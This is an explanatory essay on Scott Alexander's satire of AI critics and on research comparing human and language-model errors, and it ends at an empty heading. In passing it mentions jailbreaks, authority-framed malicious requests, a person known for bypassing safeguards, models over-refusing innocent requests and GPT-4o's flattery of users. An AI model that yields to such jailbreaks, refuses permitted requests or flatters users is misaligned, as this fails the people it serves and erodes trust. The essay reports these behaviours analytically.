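# Scott Alexander's "What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?" and double standards in judging AI

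## What does the essay say, and whom does it parody?

*What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* is a satirical dialogue about artificial intelligence (AI) that Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in early September 2025. In it, God and Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, argue as guests on a podcast. Iblis takes the complaints that critics usually make about AI systems and applies them to humans. God, who made the humans, defends them much as a technology executive defends a product.

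Alexander is a practising psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex before its successor, Astral Codex Ten, according to the introduction to *An Interview with Scott Alexander*. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity. He takes the power and danger of AI seriously. In the comments below the dialogue, he gave about a 50% chance that AI will obviously have changed humanity forever by the late 2030s.

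### The terms

Many of the jokes depend on technical vocabulary. A large language model, or language model for short, is an AI system that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to answer, reason and carry out tasks. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten showed the difference between the two stages with a small model called Qwen 2.5. When asked about the capital and language of France after only the first stage, the model produced more questions, including ones about the currency of France and the capital of Australia. After the second stage, it replied that the capital is Paris and the official language is French.

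Critics say that AI models hallucinate, which means they produce false statements as if they were facts. Critics also say that models pattern-match, answering from surface resemblance to familiar examples without understanding the problem, and that they lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and behave that a system can use to work out its answers.

Developers have put much of their hope in scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. "Scaling laws" are the regular curves that relate this growth to performance. Developers have also added a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This appears in the dialogue as "Thinking Mode".

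### A podcast with God as a guest

The host in the dialogue is a fictional version of Dwarkesh Patel, who advertises his real show as "deeply researched interviews". The show often discusses when artificial general intelligence (AGI), the point at which machines match human intelligence in all areas, will arrive. One episode is titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Alexander copies the format of the show's transcripts, with a speaker's name before each line, and has his fictional Patel calm the guests and propose compromises.

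Patel had already discussed the comparison between AI and human evolution, on which the whole satire rests. In the podcast episode *Human evolution and AI evolution*, host Spencer Greenberg (2024) and Patel discussed how the development of AI is like and unlike that of humans. Patel's interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a segment called "Monkeys Inventing Humans".

Alexander takes his title from Psalm 8, which asks why God should care about mankind. Iblis is a natural choice for the sceptic because in the Quran he refuses to bow to Adam, objecting that God made Adam from mere clay. He holds the same grudge in Alexander's essay.

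Iblis's evidence consists of screenshots of text messages in which he tests a human called Adam. Readers noticed that the phone's clock reads 6:66 pm. In the first version the message bubbles were reversed, so Adam appeared to be testing Iblis. Alexander corrected them and remarked in the comments that he had just written "a sophisticated theological comedy" and got the order of the bubbles wrong in every screenshot. He seems to have edited the prose as well, because a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, reproduces parts of the dialogue in slightly different words (*God, … Some of Your Early Work on Neural Networks Was Genuinely Groundbreaking*).

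### Failures of understanding

God opens by praising human mathematics and "this Terry Tao guy", the mathematician Terence Tao. Iblis grants that humans can give correct answers in controlled situations but denies that they understand any of the mathematics. His example is a human who can solve a problem he has met in school but can't solve an unfamiliar one that needs the same mathematical function. Critics make the same argument about language models, saying they do well on problems close to their training data and badly on ones that look different.

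God replies as an engineer would, by blaming the architecture. He says that without a scratchpad, humans have a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of "seven plus or minus two chunks", which is the psychologist George Miller's old estimate of the span of short-term memory. He adds that Iblis should have let the human use Thinking Mode.

Next comes the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. It describes a woman with a record of social activism and asks which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can never be more probable than the first:

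P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Many people still choose the second option. God blames the wording, because next to the longer option, the shorter one seems to imply that Linda is not a feminist. People who defend a language model after a wrong answer often blame the prompt in the same way.

Iblis then asks which weighs more, a pound of bricks or a pound of feathers. Adam falls for the trick and picks the bricks. Iblis concludes that Adam has no world model and is matching superficial features of the text, "like the word 'bricks'". One reader recalled the opposite mistake by AI models, in which a model says that a house and a pound of feathers weigh the same. It gives the trick question's stock answer even though the question is no longer a trick. The diagnosis in both cases is that a familiar association has taken the place of thought.

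Iblis turns to the claim that some humans already have "PhD level intelligence". He asked a woman with a doctorate to draw a map of Europe from memory, and he holds up the flawed result. Readers connected the phrase with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had promoted the company's GPT-5 model in such terms in August 2025. The map resembles the botched diagrams that critics collect from AI systems. A reader mentioned a favourite of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an AI-generated picture of a bicycle with its parts mislabelled.

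God's only reply is to ask whether the doctorate was in education. The fictional Patel argues that humans are not bitmaps or encyclopedias, and that a rough map could be the sign of an advanced mind, one that stores the shape of Europe in compressed form and keeps the detail for the places that matter to it. This is the most serious defence in the first half of the dialogue, because it explains how a system could fail to reproduce a map accurately and still have a usable world model.

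The last example in this group is the surgeon riddle. A father and son are in a crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, but people are puzzled because they picture a man. Language models tend to repeat the standard answer even when the riddle has changed. A reader pointed out that if someone rewrites it to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model may still answer that the surgeon is his mother.

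Iblis admits that each of his cases has an excuse, but says that together they show that humans are "obligate bullshitters" who complete a story in whatever way they are used to hearing it. The insult also parodies the charge that AI hallucinates. He adds that everything humans say is full of "um dashes", a pun on the em dashes that people regard as a sign of machine-written prose.

### The wall

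God argues that there has been progress, because a few million years ago there were only australopithecines, who could not talk, and now humans are at least visibly thinking about the question. Iblis counters that *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could not get this right either, so scaling up chimpanzee brains has failed and "biological intelligence is hitting a wall".

Several readers thought Iblis sounded like Marcus, who has long argued that language models lack a world model and that scaling will not supply one. This is an inference, since Alexander names no critic in the dialogue, but it is a good one because Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022.

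Alexander more or less believes the idea behind this joke. He wrote in the comments that evolution does not seem to have done much between chimpanzees and humans besides enlarging the brain. He reasoned that a few million years was too little time to invent a new kind of intelligence, and that the parts of the brain people use for careful thought are made of ordinary neurons. He was unsure but leaned towards thinking that deliberate reasoning is quick intuition used in a slightly different way, and he took the success of reasoning modes as further evidence for this. If he is right, Iblis's argument against scaling fails for brains, and Marcus's may fail for machines.

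### Failures of morality

When God mentions ethics, Iblis calls "human alignment" a publicity stunt. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want. Iblis says God has done "a little bit" of this by divine commandment, and that the result fails as soon as a situation differs from those in training. Readers describe the screenshot as showing a human who would never hurt a neighbour but is less firm about not hurting someone of another race. God replies that this version is obsolete and that deliberative reasoning fixed the fault.

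Iblis retorts that this comes only with constant over-refusal. His next example is about wearing a kimono, which readers took as a joke about worries over cultural appropriation. Users of language models make the same complaint about systems that refuse innocent requests. God answers that "our area-under-the-curve is steadily increasing", referring to a statistical measure of how well a system separates cases it should refuse from cases it should accept. A developer might well say this, but it would be little comfort to a user whose request has just been refused.

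Iblis moves on to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. He reports that humans are about ten times as likely to comply with a malicious request when it seems to have an authority figure behind it. This recalls Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, though Alexander mentions no study. God defends the human on the grounds that Iblis is lying to it. Iblis has told the human that everyone else considered the matter and found it acceptable, and such agreement really is some evidence.

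Iblis also admires someone named Pliny, who has discovered dozens of jailbreaks, and says "I Am A Snake" is still his favourite. The joke is that the serpent's temptation of Eve was the original jailbreak. A reader identified Pliny as Pliny the Liberator, an online persona known for bypassing language models' safeguards.

### Missed discoveries

The fictional Patel also criticizes humans, asking why they know so many facts but fail to combine them into discoveries. The real Patel had asked the same question about language models, for instance in his 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

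Alexander gives two human examples. English speakers say "a beautiful little antique blue Italian hunting cap" and would never reorder the adjectives, yet most are surprised to learn that a rule governs the order (opinion, size, age, colour, origin, purpose). Alexander first printed the rule with colour and origin in the wrong order, until a reader corrected him. In the second example, some people never notice that "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", "Baa Baa Black Sheep" and the alphabet song share a tune.

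God answers that an intelligence need not be logically omniscient, meaning that it need not know everything that follows from what it already knows. He says he once forgot whether P = NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He still remembered the axioms of arithmetic, but needed fifteen or perhaps thirty seconds to derive the answer again. Iblis asks how long it took the humans. God replies that more advanced reasoning models will arrive once brain size passes 2,000 cubic centimetres.

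### Flattery, water and money

The pace picks up towards the end, and Iblis's complaints shift from what humans can do to the resources they use. He says that all exponential curves eventually flatten into sigmoids, a standard objection to scaling laws. He also complains that each human needs eight glasses of water a day, which parodies worries about data centres' water use.

He also accuses humans of sycophancy, the term for a model's habit of flattering its user. The flattery in the screenshot is a prayer. A reader identified it as *hazan et hakol*, a Hebrew phrase from the Jewish grace after meals that praises God for feeding everyone.

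God says that this was "the 4o model", which he has replaced but kept available because some users liked it. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery, with GPT-5, then restored the old model for paying customers after users protested. A reader pointed out the parallel in the comments, and God's use of the model's name leaves little doubt that it was intended.

Other identifications are less certain, and God is best read as a composite. Iblis tells God that "some of your early work on neural networks was genuinely groundbreaking" but that he is now the worst offender. The compliment fits Geoffrey Hinton, whose research in the 1980s helped found the field, but Alexander does not say whom he has in mind. Iblis then accuses God of talking about the "image of the divine" to keep the money flowing and leave "angel investors" with the losses. This accusation fits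 Hinton less well and resembles what critics say about company heads such as Altman.

Iblis calls the enterprise a bubble that is too big to fail and grows with every geological age. He says he knows angels who have "human girlfriends" and talk to them for hours a day, and that some have fathered nephilim, the offspring of heavenly beings and women in the Book of Genesis. This corresponds to the charge against the AI companion business that talk of general intelligence is a smokescreen for selling addiction.

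### God's last speech

After mostly making excuses, God changes tone in his final speech. He tells Iblis that testing and prodding a thing until it snaps, then throwing it away for being imperfect, shows a flaw of character, a desire to hate everything. He concedes that sceptics are necessary to keep him honest. Then he says that something about humans reminds him of himself, even when they make mistakes. When they take their first steps towards real thought, or find a turn of phrase he would not have found, he says he would call it a miracle: "We're making clay think!"

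God thinks of humans as his children. He says children are stupid and make ridiculous mistakes, and a parent has to work hard to pass on good values "or else you'll have a really bad time". This is the closest the dialogue comes to the dangers in *AI 2027*. God says the scaling laws may break down at some point, but he cannot imagine not wanting to see what happens if they hold.

The speech is thin as an argument, because God refutes none of the charges and offers affection and wonder instead. It is persuasive because the reader knows that God is right about humans. The fictional Patel then closes the show by disclosing that he has invested in several forms of biological intelligence. A later episode of the real Dwarkesh Podcast includes a similar disclosure about Patel's stake in the chip company MatX.

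Alexander states no thesis. None of the three speakers draws a conclusion about language models or uses the phrase "isolated demand for rigor", Alexander's term since 2014 for a strict standard applied to one party but not to others. Readers have to work out what follows if humans fail the same tests. They could conclude that the tests are poor evidence about understanding or, as some did, that humans understand less than they suppose.

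### Earlier satires of the same kind

Other writers had already used the device. In 2010 the webcomic Dresden Codak published *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, an examination of "A.F." by "top birds", and one of Alexander's readers quoted its opening in the comments. The birds acknowledge great advances in automation, but they dismiss powered artificial flight as little more than fantasy, though futurists say it may be a reality within fifty years. Another reader had written a satire even closer to Alexander's, in which archaeologists dig up a letter by Satan that also treats humans as scaled-up chimpanzees.

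The birds and Iblis are both funny because the reader already knows they are wrong. Aeroplanes fly and humans do mathematics, so a sceptic who argues otherwise must have made a mistake somewhere. Readers in September 2025 had no such hindsight about language models, so someone who doubted that the models would ever think could laugh at Iblis without changing their mind.

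## What is an isolated demand for rigor, and do critics of AI make one?

Eleven years before the dialogue, Alexander described a kind of unfair argument that he called an isolated demand for rigor. His 2014 Slate Star Codex post, *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, starts with a story by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, the Greek thinker who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Suppose Heraclitus had bought an ox, and someone else claimed an equal right to it, arguing that it had changed since the sale and was no longer the same ox. Perry thought Heraclitus would quickly have come up with a looser notion of identity, good enough to settle who owns an ox.

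Alexander makes Heraclitus a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that identity does not exist, so the rancher has no claim to the cow. But when he later wants to put his takings in a bank and be sure of getting them back, he accepts that he will still be the same man who made the deposit.

Alexander objects only to applying the philosophy selectively. Someone who believed it could give up possessions and become a "holy madman", or could keep buying and selling while knowing that ownership has shaky foundations. If the rule applied to everyone, neither Heraclitus nor the ranchers could own anything, and people would either drop it as unworkable or invent a new kind of economy. Heraclitus profits only because he abandons the ordinary notion of ownership when it suits him, while the ranchers and the banker keep to it.

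In the essay, Alexander also imagines a Science Czar who reviews research on the minimum wage. Economists report that it helps the economy, with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong less than one time in twenty. The Czar asks for 0.01. When they meet that standard, he objects that the study is only correlational and asks for a randomized trial. They run one, and he worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. Alexander thinks each of these demands is reasonable. But when a team finds a statistically insignificant trend against the minimum wage in six Ohio restaurants, the Czar declares the matter settled.

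Nobody could have told the Czar from a careful scientist until that last study, since an isolated demand for rigor shows only when the same person judges a second case. Alexander doesn't fault the statistician Cosma Shalizi for doubting the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as hard on everything else. Alexander is suspicious of people who demand a perfect statistical proof before anyone may talk about IQ but readily quote the crime rate, which also lumps different things into one number.

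### The parity argument

Critics of AI would be making an isolated demand for rigor if they took a wrong answer as proof that a language model understands nothing but excused the same answer from a person. Linking the Astral Codex Ten dialogue to the 2014 essay is an interpretation, but a natural one. Near the end of that essay, Alexander suggests testing a statistical argument for the truth of the Gospels by checking whether it works equally well for Mormonism, "the control group for Christianity". In the dialogue, humans are the control group for AI. Alexander made a similar comparison in the comments when a reader dismissed language models as next-token predictors. He replied that this was like calling humans gene-spreaders, because it names the goal that shaped the system but doesn't explain how the system works.

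With the question about bricks and feathers as the example, the argument runs as follows. It can be called the parity argument.

1. Some people say that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of feathers.
2. Many of those people understand weight perfectly well.
3. So a person's wrong answer to this question does not show that the person fails to understand weight.
4. A language model's wrong answer is the same kind of evidence as a person's, unless some relevant difference separates the two.
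5. The critic has named no such difference.
6. So the wrong answer alone does not show that the model fails to understand weight.

The critic's inference relies on the rule that anything that fails the question lacks understanding. Even one person who fails it but does understand is a counterexample.

A critic can stay consistent in three ways. One is to accept the conclusion for humans too, as Iblis does. A reader of the dialogue did this, writing that humans have no general intelligence either. The position is coherent, but it weakens the criticism of AI. If most adults do not understand weight, then a lack of understanding evidently does not stop people from building houses, and saying that a machine lacks understanding becomes a much milder criticism. A consistent critic can also still be wrong. The 2014 essay ends with a gunfight in which Socrates shoots the sophist Protagoras, despite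 Protagoras's boast that he alone was consistent because he had said from the start that his own interest decided what was true.

The critic can also avoid the double standard by dropping the test. The critic would lose one piece of evidence but may still believe on other grounds that models lack understanding.

The remaining option is to name a relevant difference between humans and models, and most of the serious disagreement is about this. Some readers said that humans learn from a handful of examples and models from trillions of words. Others said that machines make different kinds of errors, which is a claim about the test records. A difference is relevant only if it changes what a wrong answer is evidence of. Brains consist of cells and models consist of numbers, but this doesn't explain why answering "bricks" should reveal ignorance in a model and haste in a human. One reader mocked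 explanations that only name the difference, writing that humans understand words because the signals arrive at a part of the brain called the "understandala", where they become understood.

Another reader said they had long used the question "Does this rule out humans?" as a first filter for deciding whether a claim about AI was worth engaging with. They used it mostly against people who say that AI can never compete with humans or endanger them, and admitted that it does not settle whether AI will become dangerous. The test is useful for rejecting arguments that prove too much, but an argument that passes it may still be bad.

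### What the argument can prove

The parity argument removes a reason to think that a model does not understand, but it gives no reason to think that it does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, put this in terms of performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. They also imagine a language model that adds by looking up sums in a giant memorized table. It would get those sums right but still be incompetent at addition, because it could not handle a sum that was not in the table.

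A critic could retreat to a weaker claim, that a wrong answer is some evidence against understanding even if it is not proof. That is correct, and the rule for updating odds shows how far it goes:

odds of understanding after the answer = odds before × P(wrong answer | understands) / P(wrong answer | does not understand)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who does not understand weight is four times as likely to give a wrong answer about the bricks as someone who does. An observer who starts out 99% sure that an ordinary adult understands weight will still be about 96% sure after the adult answers wrongly. If the same observer starts out 50% sure that a language model understands weight, a wrong answer lowers that to 20%. The observer has applied the same rule to both, so different verdicts do not by themselves reveal a double standard. But most of the difference comes from what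 the observer believed beforehand, and a critic who reasons this way has to defend that belief with something other than the wrong answer.

Iblis has a version of this in mind when he says that each case has an excuse but the whole collection is damning. Independent failures are stronger evidence together. If two of them each favor his conclusion by four to one, together they favor it by sixteen to one. But if a single habit, such as answering too fast, produces them all, the tenth example adds little to the first. And since humans commit every failure in Iblis's collection, the whole collection cannot prove that they understand nothing any more than one failure could.

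The parity argument concerns only what someone may infer from a fault about the mind or mechanism behind it. It is easily confused with the retort "you do it too", which excuses a fault by pointing to someone else's. The parity argument does not excuse the fault. If a model invents a court case, the client still has a problem, even if lawyers sometimes invent cases too.

### Fair play for the machine

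The complaint that machines are held to a double standard dates back to at least 1947. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Alan Turing (1947) asked the London Mathematical Society for "fair play for the machine" (quoted in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*). Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Turing was answering an objection from logic, which holds that, by Kurt Gödel's theorem or a similar argument, any machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could. Turing replied that the machine could be allowed to guess and sometimes be wrong. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and their colleagues let them try again, but he expected people not to give the machine another chance. He said in the lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent"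 (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

A few years later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing added that mathematicians who can find entirely new methods will unavoidably make mistakes, and that the most reliable people seldom find such methods. This goes further than the parity argument because it treats some errors as a by-product of intelligence. It does not apply to the bricks example, where the person who gets it wrong has not tried anything new.

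Turing also tried the reversal that Alexander later built a dialogue on. In 1950, he proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, but he conceded that the game might be unfair to the machine. He pointed out that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this bias "anthropofabulation" in 2013. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains it as the habit of measuring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do. In grammar tests, for example, a researcher might expect a neural network to be nearly perfect before crediting it with human-like ability, while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. The researcher could be fair in either of two ways. If something incidental keeps a model from showing its knowledge of grammar, the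 researcher can discount some of its slips too. If people's slips reflect their real ability more closely than linguists have assumed, the researcher should count them and test people and models under matching conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf think that AI research as a whole applies a double standard to language models. Psychologists who study people are wary of inferring competence from success and incompetence from failure. Researchers who study language models, they write, apply that caution almost only to success. They suspect a decent motive, the wish to discourage people from reading human qualities into software. They did not count papers to establish the pattern, but they give an example. One team had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback,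 while the models had received none. Once he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The original comparison made an isolated demand for rigor, even though no one involved was acting in bad faith.

One argument for judging language models by comparison with humans is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and the models learn from text that humans wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point but don't require models to work the same way, since a model might do addition by a sound general method that no human uses. Such differences also limit the parity argument, which can excuse only the failures that people share. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both reading human tendencies too easily into a model's output and holding models to standards that humans would not meet.

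### When a double standard is justified

The 2014 essay barely discusses when unequal strictness is right, though one of its own examples raises the question. The journalist Matt Yglesias had opposed humanitarian air strikes because the money would do more good in malaria prevention. Alexander thought the figures were wrong, and added that Yglesias would never apply the same test to the public broadcaster PBS. A reason for being stricter has to concern what the standard measures. Air strikes kill people and so need a better justification than television does, but Yglesias's complaint was about value for money, and money spent on PBS could also have gone to malaria prevention.

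High stakes can justify keeping an unreliable model out of a hospital, but they don't change what its mistakes show about how well it understands medicine.

A better reason for demanding more evidence from AI is that we have less background knowledge about it. Millière and Rathkopf define the bias as applying human standards "without adequate justification", a condition missing from Alexander's essay, and they explain why a justification may exist. A psychologist can draw conclusions from a person's test result because so much is already known about how people work, and nobody can assume that the same holds for a language model. It is therefore reasonable to require more tests of a model than of a student. But the same ignorance also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a model's failure, which critics mention less often.

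The accusation can also be abused. Suppose a researcher asks whether a model saw the test questions during training, and the developer calls this an isolated demand for rigor. The question is fair, and examiners keep exam papers secret for the same reason. Even a truly isolated demand can be worth meeting. Showing that the Science Czar is biased, for example, does not weaken his first three objections. In 2022 a researcher who questioned how a book-length report had chosen its reviewers admitted that the demand was isolated, since few similar organisations had a formal process, but made it anyway because a report of that scope deserved a careful review.

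It can also be hard to tell whether someone has been inconsistent. In the comments on the 2014 essay, a reader accused the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky of applying the scientific method to everything except his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics. Others replied that Yudkowsky applied Bayesian reasoning (updating odds based on evidence) to everything, and regarded the scientific method as a rough approximation to it. He had made an exception only if the standard was the scientific method rather than Bayesian reasoning.

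An accusation of making an isolated demand for rigor is stronger when the accuser can show that the same critic applied different standards to similar cases. In another dispute from 2022, a critic said that Yudkowsky and the heads of two AI companies could not claim a good "track record" based on informal predictions, and that the phrase should be kept for scored forecasts. The same critic then endorsed a post that used equally informal predictions to give Yudkowsky a bad track record. To make the same accusation against a particular critic of language models, one would need to know how that critic judges a person who makes a similar mistake, such as answering "bricks".

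## Do people fail the tests held against language models?

People fail several of the tests that critics hold against language models, often in large numbers. Psychologists measured some of these failures decades before the models existed. But few researchers have given people and models the same questions under the same conditions, so most comparisons use human and model results from different teams.

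### Four familiar tests

Tversky and Kahneman published the Linda question in 1983. When they gave 142 undergraduates only the two options, 85% said Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They also tested whether the wording was to blame, which is the excuse God offers in the dialogue. When they changed the shorter option to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still chose wrongly, so the wording explains some of the errors but not most of them.

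OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 made the same mistake when the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave it the question. Later models usually get the standard version right, though they may have memorized it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which another team changed the names in such problems or added celebrities and irrelevant details. The models' answers depended partly on these superficial features.

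The surgeon riddle is hard for people in its original form. When Mikaela Wapman and Deborah Belle of Boston University gave it to psychology students and to children, only about 15% of each group suggested that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Language models, whose training data contains the riddle many times, have trouble with altered versions instead. In 2025, researchers at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York rewrote the riddle so that the surgeon was explicitly the boy's father, and some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. People make a similar mistake when psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answer two, even if they know that the ark was Noah's.

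Malek and colleagues built a test from 97 well-known puzzles, changing a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the colours would have to fall to zero together, which means the difference between their numbers would have to reach zero. Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three, and the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, so none can reach zero. The easy version starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off until all of them are maroon.

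OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles but only 20% of the easy versions. The company's later reasoning model o3 solved 88% of the originals and 74% of the easy versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, the reasoning model o1 wrongly gave almost exactly the solution to the famous original. Malek and colleagues did not test any people, because they assumed people would find the easy versions obvious.

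Iblis complains that humans cannot apply school mathematics to an unfamiliar problem, and there is good evidence for this. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2025 on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them did complex arithmetic correctly at work, but they could not solve sums that were no harder when these were set in the abstract form that schools use. Children at nearby schools who had never sold anything in a market had the opposite difficulty, and only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

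The models had a different weakness. They did worse when a puzzle resembled one they knew than when its setting was unfamiliar, which is almost the reverse of Iblis's complaint. When Malek and colleagues retold 64 of their easy puzzles in new settings, for example with football fans in place of the chameleons, GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, o3's rose from 75% to 80%, and every other model they tested also improved.

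Irrelevant information misleads both people and models. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total, and scores fell by as much as 65%. Malek and colleagues added 60 irrelevant sentences to longer problems. The score of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fell from 75% to 50%, while o1's fell from 50% to 45%, a drop of one problem in a set of 20. Neither team tested people on its problems, and the French schoolchildren are a weak comparison for systems that developers advertise as experts.

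### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026, a new trick question spread online. You want to wash your car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? The car has to be there, so you should drive, but chatbots often recommended walking. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one arguing that starting the car and finding a space would take longer than the walk.

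The startup Opper asked 53 models the question and made each choose one of the two answers. According to its founder's summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 chose to drive on a single run, and only 5 did so consistently over ten runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* includes a human baseline because people kept telling the founder that humans would fail too. The data company Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same question with the same two choices, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive, beating 48 of the 53 models. Rapidata places short surveys in mobile apps, where users can answer one instead of watching an advertisement. They gain nothing by being right, so some probably tap at random to get back to their game. The score would have been the same if 57% of respondents had tapped at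 random and the rest had all answered correctly. The survey is therefore better evidence of how people answer in a hurry than of what they can work out.

In its one answer to Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, correctly chose to drive and gave the right reason, that walking would leave the dirty car at home.

In the table below, only the Linda and car wash rows compare people and models on the same question.

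| Test | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda question | 15% right | GPT-3 wrong | Answers vary with the wording |
| Famous puzzles made easy | Not tested | GPT-4o 20% right | o3 74% right |
| Known skill in a new setting | 1% of schoolchildren solved a market problem | GPT-4o 52% right | o3 80% right |
| Maths with irrelevant sentences | 22% of children avoided the trap (captain's age) | GPT-4o 40% right | R1 50% right |
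| Car wash | 71.5% right | GPT-5 right in 7 of 10 runs | Claude Opus 4.8 right in its only run |

### A five-year-old against GPT-3

Three years before the dialogue, Alexander argued with Marcus about whether larger models would learn to reason. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander put Marcus's questions for GPT models to "the local five-year-old". She scored 73%, and GPT-3 scored 63%. He pointed out that a five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that adults have, and asked whether she had a world model.

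The trial was tiny. Alexander did not give the number of questions, but his earlier post *My Bet* covers 15 of Marcus's prompts and, on the stricter marking, gives an advanced version of GPT-3 nine and a half points. That is 63%, so the child probably got 11 out of 15. If so, they were only one and a half points apart. Alexander did the marking himself. The questions were also biased against GPT-3, since Marcus had published them as examples of what earlier GPT models got wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that Alexander had taken only six prompts from their article on GPT-3. Their full set had 157 tests, of which the original GPT-3 passed 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16.

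Surge AI, a company that does human evaluation for AI developers, tried some of the same prompts on adults in 2022. In one, a lawyer due in court has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and the respondent has to finish the sentence about what to wear. GPT-3's completion had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, which Marcus took as a failure of social reasoning. Six of the 15 people gave the same answer. Most of them were plainly joking, and one hoped the outfit would distract the jury from the evidence. They knew how lawyers dress but had no reason to think that anyone wanted a sensible answer, and the model hadn't been instructed to give one either.

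### Giving both sides the same chance

In a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a difference in performance is evidence of a difference in competence only if both sides had a similar chance to show what they could do. He recommended giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to suit each. In an earlier experiment, he and Zhenglong Zhou had used images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that vision systems confidently label as familiar objects. When people had to choose from the machine's labels, they tended to pick the same ones it had. The machine's labels had seemed foolish partly because it could not answer that the picture was only a pattern.

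Lampinen's work on nested clauses shows the same problem in language. He reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. They improved with practice, which the models had not had until he gave them examples.

Unequal treatment can favour the models too. Jennifer Hu and colleagues disputed a finding that models are poor judges of grammar. They measured which of two sentences each model gave the higher probability, instead of asking it whether a sentence was grammatical. Evelina Leivada, Fritz Günther and Vittoria Dentella replied that this held models and people to different standards and overestimated AI performance. They had a point, since the people had been required to state a judgement. The right method depends on what is being tested. Probabilities may show what a model has learned about grammar, while direct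 questions show whether it can use that knowledge to answer.

Sometimes the form of the input causes the failure. Models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Software first divides a text into tokens, which often contain several letters, and gives the model a number for each token rather than its spelling. One reader of the dialogue compared the task to spelling "phlegm" after only hearing the word.

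The counting test by Malek and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave each model five attempts at a passage and required only one correct count. GPT-4o could always count how often a given word appeared, but it could count a given letter in only 15% of passages. Part of the gap may be because letters occur more often than words. The reasoning model o1 counted the letters correctly every time, at least in passages of a few hundred words or fewer. By late 2025, a reader reported that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all counted the letters in words like "strawberry" correctly, so that criticism of the leading models is now out of date. Models that can run code can also count letters with a one-line program.

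### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

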